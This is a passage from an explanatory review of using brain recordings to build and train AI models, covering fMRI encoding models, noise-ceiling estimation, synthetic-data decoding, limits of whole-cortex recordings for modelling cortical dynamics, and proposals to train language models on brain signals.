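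In monkeys and people, researchers have mostly used forecasting to train decoders. In 2025 Joel Ye and colleagues trained a model to predict the next step in 2,000 hours of spiking activity and movement from more than 30 monkeys and people with implants. This training improved movement decoding on eight tasks. But the team concluded that scaling up further was unlikely to solve the problems caused by differences between implants and repetitive movements in the data.

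Other groups have trained models on fMRI recordings without the stimulus. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, say that such models capture the brain's own dynamics but have not yet beaten stimulus-based models on public benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly test how well models predict responses to stimuli, so they provide little evidence of how well the models forecast future activity. No benchmark comparable to ZAPBench exists for the human cortex.

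### More hours, more people and bigger models

In 2023 Antonello, Vaidya and Huth found that predictions of fMRI responses to language improved with the logarithm of the amount of training data, which means that each doubling of the data adds the same amount to the score. If 10 hours gave a correlation of 0.20 and 20 hours gave 0.22, reaching 0.24 would take 40 hours and 0.26 would take 80.

Later studies found the same pattern. TRIBE v2 improved logarithmically with hours of data per person and did not level off within the available data. The fMRI-tuned speech model's predictions of electrical recordings also improved with the logarithm of the number of stories. Meta's paper takes the lack of a plateau as a sign that the ceiling is still some way off. That may be right, but each extra hour adds less than the one before, and the gains must eventually level off because no score can exceed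 the noise ceiling.

Training on more people improves results less reliably than training on more hours from each person. Hubert Banville and colleagues at Meta reported in 2025 that how well images could be decoded from brain activity depended mainly on the amount of data per person, and that adding people brought little gain. Moussa and Toneva added a second fMRI dataset to RABBiT's training and saw no consistent improvement. The mouse model did gain from pooling data across mice, but its advantage was clearest when a new mouse had provided little data. Recordings from other individuals seem to be a good starting point for modeling a new individual, but they don't seem to substitute well for more hours from someone already well recorded.

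Ying and colleagues tested whether larger AI models predict brain activity better, using data from the Algonauts 2025 challenge, a competition to predict four people's fMRI responses to films. They compared nine models ranging from 4.7 billion to 104 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The best, Qwen3-Omni, was far from the largest. The correlation between size and score was 0.71 before brain-tuning and 0.60 after, which the researchers call a weak relationship. With only nine models, the true relationship could be much weaker or stronger.

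Brain-tuning made a clearer difference, raising the correlation on validation episodes from 0.291 to 0.326. The team used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves Qwen3-Omni's own weights unchanged. The gain disappeared when they shifted the fMRI recordings in time relative to the films, so it depended on the content of the recordings. Retraining all 20 billion weights in the part of the model they used gave no further improvement.

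The table shows scores on the challenge's two hidden test sets, as average correlations across 1,000 brain regions. TRIBE is the predecessor of TRIBE v2.

| System | New episodes of *Friends* | Other films |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni, not brain-tuned, linear readout | 0.287 | 0.187 |
| TRIBE, one model | 0.303 | 0.196 |
| Ying and colleagues, best single model | 0.327 | 0.228 |
| Ying and colleagues, 15 models combined | 0.341 | 0.247 |
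| Ying and colleagues, 261 models combined | 0.343 | 0.248 |

Every system did about 30% worse on unfamiliar films. Combining models helped, but 261 were hardly better than 15. If each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ models has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

Adding models shrinks only the second term. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, the first term remains no matter how many models are added. Changing the underlying AI model or the readout made the errors more varied, while changing the random starting point or the selection of training data had little effect.

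### Why a high score can mislead

Dividing a raw correlation by the noise ceiling gives a fair score only if the ceiling itself is right, and researchers have to estimate it. When a model predicts the average response over $n$ repeats of a stimulus, the highest possible correlation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\eta^2/n}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the signal variance and $\eta^2$ the noise variance, as before. If the two are equal, the ceiling is 0.71 for a single response and 0.89 for an average of four.

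This formula assumes that the signal is identical in every repeat. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where it differs. In many film and story datasets, several people each see or hear the material once, and researchers treat the people as if they were repeats. Their brains respond differently, and the usual methods count these differences as noise. An encoding model fitted to each person could predict some of the differences, so the true ceiling is higher than the estimate.

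Underestimating the ceiling makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a model has a raw correlation of 0.3 and researchers estimate the ceiling at 0.5. They would report a score of 60% of the ceiling, but if the true ceiling were 0.75, the correct score would be 40%. Maier and colleagues think this problem may explain why published scores sometimes exceed the supposed maximum. When researchers know only that the ceiling is at least 0.5, the paper recommends reporting a range, which here would run from 30% (if the ceiling is 1) to 60%.

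TRIBE v2 and RABBiT both predict a group's average response better than a typical person's scan does, but this is also easier than it sounds because the scan contains noise that the models' predictions don't. Moussa and Toneva therefore treat agreement between people as a measure of reliability rather than a strict ceiling on model performance.

Even with a correct ceiling, two models can score alike for different reasons. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) compared image-recognition networks with untrained copies whose weights were random. In some cases, the trained and untrained versions had almost identical scores. An untrained network can't recognize anything, but its activity still depends on where an image is light or dark, and a fitted readout can use that to predict responses in the early visual cortex.

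To tell them apart, the researchers used fMRI from eight people who had each seen the same 515 images several times. They identified patterns of activity across voxels that returned reliably when an image was repeated, and measured how much of each pattern a network's predictions captured. They found 29 pairs of trained and untrained networks with the same design and nearly equal scores. In 21 of these pairs, the trained network captured clearly more of the reliable patterns, by a margin larger than the usual difference between two human brains used as predictors. The study covered only early and intermediate visual areas, so the results may differ in regions that handle language or planning.

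fMRI scores have another weakness, which is that neighbouring points on the cortex tend to rise and fall together. A model can score well at thousands of points by predicting the average activity of each region. Moussa and Toneva checked for this by subtracting the regional averages, and RABBiT still predicted some of the finer detail.

### Training a decoder on predicted recordings

A model that predicts brain responses can also produce synthetic recordings for images that nobody has viewed in a scanner. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (Benchetrit, Careil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these recordings could help train a decoder. The researchers used two fMRI datasets of people looking at photographs, kept between 10% and 100% of each person's real recordings, and added up to 16 synthetic responses for every real one. They then tested the decoder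 on real recordings only, counting a success if the photograph the person had seen was among its top ten choices.

Synthetic data helped most when real data were scarce, raising accuracy by up to 68%. With synthetic data, a simple linear decoder needed about four hours of real recordings per person to match one trained on all 13.3 hours in one dataset, and about seven hours to match one trained on ten hours in the other.

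Beyond a certain amount, adding more synthetic data stopped helping and sometimes made decoding worse. The benefit peaked at roughly four to eight synthetic responses for each real one with the linear decoder, and at around four with a more powerful neural network decoder, whose gains were smaller and less consistent. The best ratio varied with the dataset, so a laboratory would have to find it by testing on real recordings.

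TRIBE v2's responses worked better than both a shuffled control and random noise, so the match between each image and its predicted response mattered. But TRIBE v2 predicts an average person's response, so it can't supply the details of an individual's brain. In the dataset with ten hours per person, a linear decoder trained only on synthetic responses did no better than guessing. Benchetrit and colleagues think that synthetic data help by giving the decoder a wider variety of images and the response patterns that people have in common, which keeps it from fitting chance patterns in a small set of real recordings.

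## Would whole-cortex recordings be enough to model human cortical dynamics?

The most ambitious claim about brain data is that a recording of the whole cortex would be enough to build a working model of it. No existing method could make such a recording neuron by neuron, but suppose that one could, and that it ran for months. The claim then has three steps:

1. Cortical activity evolves by some rule, so its state at one moment largely determines its state at the next.
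2. A network that learns to predict the next state from the present one learns this rule.
3. Running the network on its own output reproduces the person's thinking, or produces training data for other AI models.

Training a model on whole-cortex recordings is attractive because nobody would have to understand the brain first. Language models learned grammar by predicting the next word, without anyone programming it in, and a cortex model might learn the rules of thought in a similar way.

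### Proposals for learning from cortical activity

*Telepathy Is (Algorithmically) Easy*, a 2026 blog post, proposes part of this as a way for people to exchange thoughts directly. It assumes the necessary hardware exists. Thousands of decoders would run across the surface of the brain. They would first learn how the wearer's brain responds to a virtual-reality headset and a suit that produces touch sensations. Over the next few months, a model would learn to predict what the wearer was about to write or say, at first one second ahead and eventually ten or more. Two people would then connect through a shared translator model and improve it by talking to each other.

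The post puts the chance that thought-sharing fails entirely at about 45%, with predicting upcoming text the most likely point of failure. When a reader asked for evidence that such prediction was possible, the writer cited a small study with 45% accuracy for upcoming speech and 68% for speech in progress. The reader replied that the 68% came from choosing among ten short phrases that the participant had been told to say. The writer conceded this, but still estimated that 2023 methods could predict upcoming words from a 125,000-word vocabulary with 60 to 75% accuracy, and that a hundred times the resolution should raise this to at least 95%. That is a large leap from the study, because its participant knew each phrase before speaking, whereas people in conversation often haven't settled on their words ten seconds ahead.

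The post calls for about a million times the resolution of a 256-electrode implant, or roughly one channel for every 60 cortical neurons. The post's model would only have to translate between neural activity and text, which is much less than a model of cortical dynamics would have to do.

The pseudonymous writer gwern has suggested something closer to the full claim. Researchers would show the same images to many people while recording their brains, then train one network to match each person's recordings in turn. On this view, each brain runs its own version of a common algorithm, and the network should learn what the versions share rather than copy any one person.

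Another idea is to train a network to predict a person's brain activity and send the predictions back through electrodes, so that the network works like extra brain tissue. Its proponents call the idea highly speculative, but they hope the brain and the network would adapt to each other, which might make up for having few electrodes.

### Inputs from outside the cortex

The first step of the claim is only partly true of the cortex, which contains less than a fifth of the brain's neurons. Almost all sensory signals reach it through the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that also passes signals between cortical areas. The hippocampus, another deep structure, helps people recall recent events, such as where they parked this morning, and a cortical recording would miss its signals. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, change how large groups of neurons respond. *From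 Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) notes that these chemicals can reconfigure the state of a whole circuit.

A more complete version of the rule is therefore

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t, u_t, W_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the activity of the cortex, $u_t$ is everything that reaches it from outside, and $W_t$ is the strength of its synapses. There is also some randomness, because synapses don't release their chemical signals every time. A whole-cortex recording contains only $r$.

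Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, show how much a missing input can matter, using a simulated zebrafish whose visual circuit has 36 units and known equations. When they forecast the circuit's activity with its true equations but set the visual input to zero, the forecasts were worse than assuming each unit would stay at its recent average. Activity in the equations dies away without input, but the simulated fish was still watching moving stripes. When they restored the visual input, the error fell almost to zero.

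A trained model might forecast better than the true equations did here, because it could learn to guess the missing input from recent activity. But it would then have learned a different rule from the circuit's. Anyone who chose models by forecast error alone would have rejected the true equations.

Cameras and microphones could record what a person sees and hears, which would supply part of $u$. They would not capture dopamine levels or signals from the hippocampus.

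### Can history stand in for hidden variables?

Defenders of the claim have a good reply, which is that the past activity of the cortex contains traces of whatever influenced it. Suppose a device records a variable $x$ but not a second variable $z$ that affects it:

$$x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.5z(t) \qquad z(t+1) = 0.8z(t)$$

If $x$ is 14 now, it will next be 16.6 if $z$ is 8, but 12.6 if $z$ is 0. The present value of $x$ is therefore not enough for a forecast. The previous value supplies what is missing, because rearranging the first equation gives

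$$z(t-1) = \frac{x(t) - 0.9x(t-1)}{0.5}$$

One step later, $z$ is 0.8 times this. Putting that value into the first equation eliminates $z$:

$$x(t+1) = 1.7x(t) - 0.72x(t-1)$$

If $x$ has just gone from 10 to 14, the forecast is 1.7 × 14 − 0.72 × 10 = 16.6. This is exactly right, and it uses no measurement of $z$.

Mathematicians have found conditions under which the same method works for much more complicated systems. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (2021) shows that a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, can learn such rules from data. When data were scarce, it predicted the behavior of a simple model of interacting species better than a network without this memory did. Its advantage shrank as the number of variables grew, which is discouraging for a system as large as the cortex.

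In the ZAPBench zebrafish recordings, Lueckmann and colleagues found that models given about four minutes of past activity generally forecast better than models given a few seconds, especially when predicting further ahead. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) argues that if a few underlying variables drive many neurons, recording a subset of those neurons can reveal how the variables change over time. Its simplest calculation assumes that researchers already know how each recorded neuron relates to the variables. In practice, they would have to estimate this from the activity, which is why the paper calls for large recordings.

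Noise weakens the reply. Suppose each measurement of $x$ has an independent random error with a typical size of 1. The typical error in the forecast is then

$$\sqrt{1.7^2 + 0.72^2} \approx 1.85$$

If the device also measured $z$ with the same amount of noise, the error would be only about 1.03. A longer history lets a model average out some of the noise.

An unrecorded input to $z$ does more damage. If $z(t+1) = 0.8z(t) + u(t)$, then

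$$x(t+1) = 1.7x(t) - 0.72x(t-1) + 0.5u(t-1)$$

In the example, an input of 4 at the earlier step would raise the next value of $x$ from 16.6 to 18.6. No history of $x$ could have revealed this, because the input had not yet affected $x$. One step later, its effect is visible and the forecasts are accurate again until another input arrives.

Past cortical activity can therefore make up for not recording a hidden variable that evolves on its own, but not for missing new information from outside the cortex. The cortex constantly receives outside input. Some of this input is predictable from cortical activity, because the thalamus and hippocampus also receive signals from the cortex and partly respond to them. We don't know how much is predictable in a person.

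### Stored memories, rare states and other people

Synapses are harder to infer than inputs because they can affect what a person will do later without affecting their current brain activity. A woman who learns a door code in the morning stores it in the strengths of her synapses, and her cortical activity may show no sign of it until she reaches the keypad that evening. Two people could in principle have the same cortical activity at one moment and different activity a second later, because only one of them knows the code.

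If the recording included the moment she learned the code, a model might be able to infer what had changed. But adults learned most of what they know before any recording began, and if a fact never comes up during the recording, a model has little data to learn it from. People also keep learning, so a model with fixed weights would gradually become less accurate. To stay accurate, it would need a second rule for how activity changes synapses.

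Months of recording might also include no bereavement, emergency or scientific discovery, and a model that works well on ordinary days could fail when one occurs. A similar failure occurred with the simulated zebrafish. Lueckmann and colleagues had a language model write and improve forecasting programs, using activity from three patterns of visual motion. The best program beat the standard forecasting methods on new data from the same three patterns, but the programs relied on statistical shortcuts and failed on a fourth.

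For the real fish, ZAPBench similarly kept one of nine visual conditions out of training. The video-based model beat the others on this condition when forecasting one step ahead, but not over longer periods.

A model could avoid these failures on many new patterns of activity if it learned the true rule for how each neuron responds to its own inputs, because that rule stays much the same whether or not the overall pattern is familiar. But a good forecast on familiar days doesn't show that a model has learned these rules. This matters for the third step of the claim, because reproducing how a mathematician solves a new problem requires a model that works in states that were never recorded.

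Recording many people would cover more states, but neurons don't match up one to one between people. *Deep probabilistic model synthesis enables unified modeling of whole-brain neural activity* (2026) addresses this problem in larval zebrafish with a single model for several individuals. A model built this way from human recordings would probably be generic. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay on copying brains in software, expects this of the first such copies because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. That would rule out reproducing a particular person's thinking, but not gwern's proposal, which only needs what people have in common.

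### Running a model on its own output

To think on its own, a model would have to use each prediction as the starting point for the next, so its errors would feed back into it. If every step adds an error of $e$ and multiplies the existing error by $\lambda$, the error after $n$ steps is

$$e\,\frac{\lambda^n - 1}{\lambda - 1}$$

With one-millisecond steps, the error levels off at 100 times $e$ if $\lambda$ is 0.99. If $\lambda$ is 1.01, the error reaches about 2 million times $e$ after one second, and the forecast is worthless. In a real brain, the growth would vary with the brain's state and eventually stop, because neurons have a maximum firing rate.

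Defenders can reply that the model doesn't need to match the person's exact activity, since someone who works through the same problem twice doesn't produce the same spikes each time. The model's activity only has to stay realistic and lead to the same kinds of thought. This is a reasonable standard, but a model can forecast accurately without meeting it. If a neuron is equally likely to be silent or very active, a model that minimizes squared error will predict something halfway between, which never happens. A model that feeds such averages back into itself can drift into states that no brain is ever in. Language models avoid this by choosing one of the possible next words instead of blending them, and a cortex model could do the same with patterns of activity.

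Lueckmann and colleagues scored ZAPBench forecasts by average error, which they acknowledge is a weak test of realism. They suggest also checking whether forecast activity fluctuates as real activity does. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) says that existing methods struggle to combine accurate next-step forecasts with realistic brain states, whole-brain scale, coverage of behaviour and interpretability.

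Long forecasts are difficult even when judged by average error. One simple baseline in ZAPBench predicts each neuron's average response to the stimulus on screen. Only 53 of 120 runs of models given a short history beat this baseline when forecasting about 30 seconds ahead.

### Observing and intervening

A model can forecast undisturbed activity perfectly and still be wrong about what causes it. Suppose a researcher in the worked example uses an electrode to raise $x$ from 14 to 15. This raises the next value of $x$ by 0.9, because $z$ hasn't changed, but the history rule predicts a rise of 1.7. In the data used to fit the rule, an unusually high $x$ was a sign that $z$ was high too, so the prediction wrongly includes the effect of a higher $z$.

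In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) found a related problem in a single simulated neuron. The neuron followed the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a 1952 description of how a nerve fibre produces a spike. Three hidden variables in the equations describe the gates that let current through the membrane. The researchers trained models on current and voltage alone, then checked whether a simple readout could recover the gate variables from each model's internal state.

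The readout from models with three internal variables explained over 99% of the variance in the gates on the kinds of experiment used in training, but only 38% on new kinds. With six internal variables, it explained 84% on the new kinds, which strongly supports the idea that history can reveal hidden variables.

But the model could recover the gates' values without recovering their dynamics. In one set of tests, the readout explained more than 99% of the variance in the fastest gate, yet the gate's rate of change in the model disagreed with the true equations. Small errors in the value of a fast variable can produce large errors in its rate of change. If a gate has a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds, an error of 0.01 in its value can become an error of 0.1 per millisecond in its rate of change. The readout's high score is also less impressive given that the voltage alone explained 97.6%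 of the variance.

Forecasts of real zebrafish activity raise the same doubt. In ZAPBench, a model that treated each neuron separately, when given a long history of activity, did about as well as more complex models that could combine information across neurons. The simpler model can't have learned how neurons influence one another, so the similar scores of the more complex models aren't evidence that they have.

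Getting causes wrong matters only for some uses. As long as nobody interferes with $x$, the history rule reproduces it exactly. The error matters when predicting the effect of a drug or an injury, or when writing signals back into a brain. Stimulating or silencing neurons during the recording would help separate causes from correlations, and Schons considers this better than observation alone. In people, researchers could do this at only a limited number of points.

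### Adding a wiring map

Brain emulation is the attempt to copy a brain in software, neuron by neuron and connection by connection. It usually starts from a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. Researchers make these maps from dead tissue, typically by cutting it into very thin slices, imaging each slice with an electron microscope and tracing the neurons from slice to slice.

A wiring map could greatly reduce the number of rules that fit a recording. Schons's figures imply roughly 3,000 to 6,000 synapses per neuron in the human brain. If each cortical neuron receives signals from at most that many of the other 16 billion, a map would leave only about one in every 3 to 5 million possible connections.

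Lueckmann and colleagues repeated their search for programs to forecast activity in the simulated zebrafish, this time specifying which connections existed. The resulting model did work on the unfamiliar pattern of motion. It also closely matched the true connection strengths, including which connections excited and which inhibited. The test was easy, since the simulation had 36 units and the researchers could record all of them perfectly.

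A wiring map is not enough by itself either. Jain and Lichtman explain that it doesn't include the strengths of synapses, the electrical properties of each cell or the effects of neuromodulators. Researchers published the first map of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but there is still no working emulation of its roughly 300 neurons. A 2024 model of the fruit fly's 140,000 neurons, based on the fly's wiring map, reproduced brain activity during feeding and grooming reasonably well. However, the researchers had to silence most of the virtual brain, and the model couldn't learn or fly.

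| Needed for a model | Recording of cortical activity | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Activity from moment to moment | Yes | No |
| Which neurons can affect which | Only by inference | Yes |
| Strength of each connection | By inference, if the connection is in use | Not directly |
| Effects of neuromodulators | Only as changes in activity | Mostly invisible |
| Memories that never came up | No | Perhaps, if structure reveals synaptic strength |
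| Structures outside the cortex | No | Yes, if the map includes them |
| Changes through learning | Yes, if they affect activity | No, the map is a single snapshot |

Wiring maps and activity recordings are most useful together, because a map limits which connections a model can have and a recording helps set their strengths. Without a map, a model might learn a substitute from the recording. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes an AI-written program for ZAPBench that learns a whole-brain correction signal to stand in for the missing wiring. Such a substitute comes from the same activity as the rest of the model, so it can't correct a mistake about causes the way an independent map could.

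A wiring map of the human brain is also a distant prospect. The largest pieces of human cortex mapped so far are about a cubic millimetre, a millionth of the brain. Extrapolating from current costs, Schons estimates that a first complete map would cost about $100 billion. The essay's optimistic forecast is a first human emulation in the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, a budget that would require cheaper mapping. The emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. For large brains, Schons expects researchers to infer activity from structure and molecules instead of recording every neuron. This is the reverse of the whole-cortex proposal, which infers structure from activity, and Schons calls this approach speculative too.

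### Results that would test the claim

Researchers could test much of the claim in zebrafish long before anyone records a whole human cortex. Using only existing recordings, they could train a model on one part of the fish's brain and withhold the rest, just as a model trained only on the human cortex would lack data from other regions. If a longer history of activity made up for most of the missing regions, that would support the claim. If forecasts stayed much worse than those made with whole-brain data, however long the history, recording the cortex alone would probably not be enough.

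A harder test is to train a model on undisturbed activity and have it predict the effects of silencing particular neurons. Jain and Lichtman propose using such predictions to judge whether anyone understands a circuit. Success across many neurons and unfamiliar situations would be strong evidence that activity alone can reveal the rule. If the model failed but one also given the wiring map succeeded, that would count heavily against the claim. The fish recorded for ZAPBench will be well suited to this comparison once its wiring map is complete, which Schons expected in 2026.

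In people, a model could be tested on predicting what someone will say several seconds ahead, on topics absent from its training. Its predictions would have to be better than those of a language model given only the conversation so far. Success would support the telepathy proposal directly but the larger claim only weakly, because a decoder can detect a planned sentence without modeling how the person arrived at it.

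The most demanding test would be to predict the effects of learning. Researchers could record an animal while it learned a new task, stop the recording, then run the model forward and compare its performance on the task with the animal's later performance. A model that passed would have inferred a change in the animal's synapses from recorded activity alone.

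## What might brain data teach a model that text and video do not?

Brain data could improve AI if it contains something useful that a model can't learn as easily from what people write, say and do, even if it isn't enough to copy a brain. Supporters disagree about which mental processes ordinary data leaves out, and about whether recordings of the cortex are the best place to find them.

### Behaviour as a partial record of thought

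In January 2026 the neuroscientist Donoso proposed training large general-purpose AI models on human brain recordings alongside the usual text and images. Brain activity produces everything a person writes or does, but much of it does not show in the writing or actions. Donoso uses $A(t)$ for a person's observable actions, $B(t)$ for their brain activity and $B^*(t)$ for the part of that activity a device records. Donoso hypothesizes that $B^*$ contains elements of $B$ that are missing from $A$.

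Two students might mark the same conclusion as true, one after working through the premises and the other by guessing. Their answers would give a model identical training data, although their brain activity would have differed. Donoso's own example is a person choosing their next word. A brain recording might show how confident the person was and whether they were weighing alternatives.

There is good evidence that reasoning and language are separate in the brain. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, found with fMRI that the brain's language regions responded little or not at all to the demands of logic problems. They also found that two people with severe aphasia, caused by damage to those regions, could still solve nonverbal logic problems even though they couldn't understand many sentences. But this doesn't show that text leaves out the content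 of reasoning, since a mathematician might find a proof without using words and still write down every step.

Donoso's hypothesis is almost certainly true as stated, because a scan also picks up things like the person's pulse. The harder question is whether a recording adds anything relevant to the task. In the notation of information theory, the requirement is

$$I(T; B^* \mid A) > 0$$

where $T$ is what the model should learn and $I$ is the information that the recording provides about $T$ beyond what the person's actions already provide. This can be zero even if the recording is full of detail. It also depends on how much behaviour researchers collect. If they timed the two students or asked how sure they were, they might identify the guess without a scanner.

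### Donoso's two training methods

Because brain data is scarce, Donoso suggests saving it for the stages of training where it might help most. One proposed method, reinforcement learning from human brain (RLHB), extends a standard technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the standard version, people rate a model's answers and a second model learns to predict the ratings. Developers then train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. RLHB would also record the raters' brains. The score for an answer would be

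$$R + \alpha V - \beta K$$

Here $R$ is the predicted rating, and $V$ is a number derived from activity in brain regions that respond to reward. The penalty $K$ keeps the model close to its original version. It is the logarithm of $p/p_0$, where $p$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that the model in training and the original model, respectively, give to the answer. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the brain signal and the penalty count.

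Suppose two answers have predicted ratings of 2.0 and 1.8 and brain signals of 0.1 and 0.7. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, they score 2.05 and 2.15 before the penalty, so training would favour the answer with the lower rating. This would improve the model if the signal reflected a preference the rater had not expressed, but would make it worse if the rater had just enjoyed being flattered.

Training also produces far more answers than people could read in a scanner, so another model would have to predict the brain signal for most of them. Donoso suggests TRIBE v2 as a possible starting point. Adding EEG to ordinary rating sessions would be cheap, but EEG is poor at detecting activity in deep structures such as the ventral striatum, one of the main reward regions Donoso wants to record. fMRI can record activity there, but the raters would have to lie still in a scanner.

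The second method, chain of thought from human brain (CoTHB), concerns reasoning. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before it answers. In CoTHB, a person would work on a reasoning step while a device recorded regions involved in choosing and changing strategies. The score for a possible next step would be

$$R - \gamma U - \beta K$$

Here $R$ and $K$ apply to the step instead of a whole answer, and $U$ is a number derived from the recording. A high $U$ is meant to indicate that the step is unreliable, so it lowers the score, and $\gamma$ controls how much. If every available step scored badly, the model could go back and try another approach.

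CoTHB depends on interpreting the signal correctly, and Donoso acknowledges that researchers can't simply infer a mental process from activity in a brain region. Recording sessions are also short, while hard problems can take people days, so what a model learned from brief puzzles might not carry over to them. Donoso's follow-up, *Toward a Reasoning Curriculum for Brain-Trained Foundation Models*, says the approach would first need a series of experiments progressing from simple, narrow tasks to open-ended reasoning.

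RLHB and CoTHB are proposals, and Donoso reports no results for either. The nearest experiments test parts of these ideas. For RLHB, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports that a robot arm learned faster with EEG signals of a person noticing an error, although *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) notes that many such systems need calibrating for each user. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used EEG to judge whether a person was satisfied with an AI-generated image and, if not, had the system try again, but they did not train the image generator on the signal. The closest test of CoTHB is *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, in which Xiao, Du and Lin (2026)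 added fMRI data from ten people to language models' training on logic problems and raised accuracy by an average of 2.2%. fMRI was too slow to follow the steps of the reasoning, so they used one pattern of brain activity for each whole problem.

### Cognitive dark matter

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that AI excels at some hard tasks and fails at some easy ones because certain mental processes, which it calls "cognitive dark matter", leave few traces in behaviour. These include metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), cognitive flexibility (changing strategy when the old one stops working), lifelong learning, social and common-sense reasoning, emotional intelligence, and abductive reasoning (forming a new explanation from observations). People mostly do these things in private or too rarely to leave much of a record online.

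Mineault and colleagues propose collecting three types of data:

| Type of data | What it would add | Brain recording needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates from cognitive models | Hidden quantities inferred from many people's choices, such as how far ahead a player plans | No |
| Process tracing | Eye and mouse movements, or a spoken account of each step | No |
| Paired neural and behavioural data | Brain activity during the same task | Yes |

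Even if they are right about what is missing, brain recordings are only one possible way to supply it, and a process that is hard to infer from behaviour can be just as hard to identify in a scan.

They also surveyed 21 intensive brain-imaging datasets and found that most of the tasks involved vision or language, where AI is already strong. The wider neuroscience literature covers planning, social reasoning and other abilities that are harder for AI, but usually in small, short experiments. Small gains from training on existing datasets would therefore be weak evidence against the proposal. The survey isn't evidence for the proposal either, because AI became good at vision and language by training on images and text, and neuroscientists may have studied the same abilities because pictures and stories are easy to present in a scanner.

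The team's first milestone is about 500 hours of well-labelled data. That figure is based on earlier datasets of roughly this size that neuroscientists reused widely, not on an estimate of how much an AI model would need. Mineault and colleagues say that no scaling laws exist for training AI on brain data, so nobody can predict how much a given amount would help. The logarithmic trends described earlier concern how well models predict brain responses, not how much brain data improves a model.

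### Checking the examples of AI failure

Some of the paper's examples are now dated. Mineault and colleagues asked three models from late 2025 (GPT-5.1 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro), ten times each, to build a web app with three chess positions in which the player could checkmate in one move. The models wrote competent code but often included invalid positions. In separate sessions, the coding agent Claude Code kept repeating a failed approach instead of checking the positions with a chess library it had already loaded. The researchers see this as a lack of metacognition and flexibility. In the August 2026 revision, they keep the example but say that newer models may no longer have the problem.

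They also cite the ARC-AGI puzzles, which require a solver to work out unstated rules, as evidence that AI lacks cognitive flexibility, but that evidence is out of date. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), the winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. A newer version, ARC-AGI-3, puts AI agents into games without telling them the rules or the goal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's low score tripled when the test setup let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% with a different one, according to an October 2026 report by EconoTimes.

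Keeping a model's notes requires no brain data, so at least some of the apparent inflexibility had a much simpler fix. The large difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores does support the paper's milder claim that people find it hard to predict where AI will fail.

The revision adds an argument based on long tasks, using data from the evaluation group METR. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. If a model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate would fall exponentially with the task's length. The length at which it succeeded 80% of the time, divided by the length at which it succeeded half the time, would be

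$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

The ratio has been about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4 and is about 0.04 for people. At these ratios, if a model and a person both complete 80% of one-hour tasks, the model would complete half of five-hour tasks and the person half of 25-hour tasks. Mineault and colleagues think people do better on long tasks because they notice their mistakes and recover from them.

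But the people in the comparison data completed only half of 90-minute tasks and about 20% of 16-hour tasks, whereas Anthropic's Mythos completes half of 16-hour tasks. If both curves kept their shape, people would overtake Mythos only on tasks of around 200 hours, where each would succeed less than 2% of the time. The human ratio could also arise because some of the people were much more skilled than others. Experts would then account for most of the successes on long tasks, even if nobody was especially good at recovering from mistakes.

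### The brain's reward functions

Adam Marblestone, who led the 2013 study of the physical limits on neural recording, thinks AI's main gap is in its training signals. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he argues that AI researchers have neglected these signals while largely mastering network architectures and learning rules. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word, but Marblestone suspects evolution gave the brain many specialised reward and loss functions, which train different regions at different stages of life.

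He draws on a theory by Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into two systems. The "learning subsystem" includes the cortex and hippocampus and starts out knowing very little. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies instincts and rewards.

A hardwired circuit can't contain concepts that a person will only learn later, so the theory has to explain how such concepts come to trigger instincts. Marblestone illustrates Byrnes's answer with a spider in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*:

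1. An innate circuit detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body and triggers a flinch.
2. Other neurons learn to predict the flinch from activity in the learning subsystem just before it.
3. Activity that represents spiders turns out to be a good predictor, so its connections to those neurons grow stronger.
4. Later, the word "spider" activates the same neurons, and the innate circuit responds although no spider is present.

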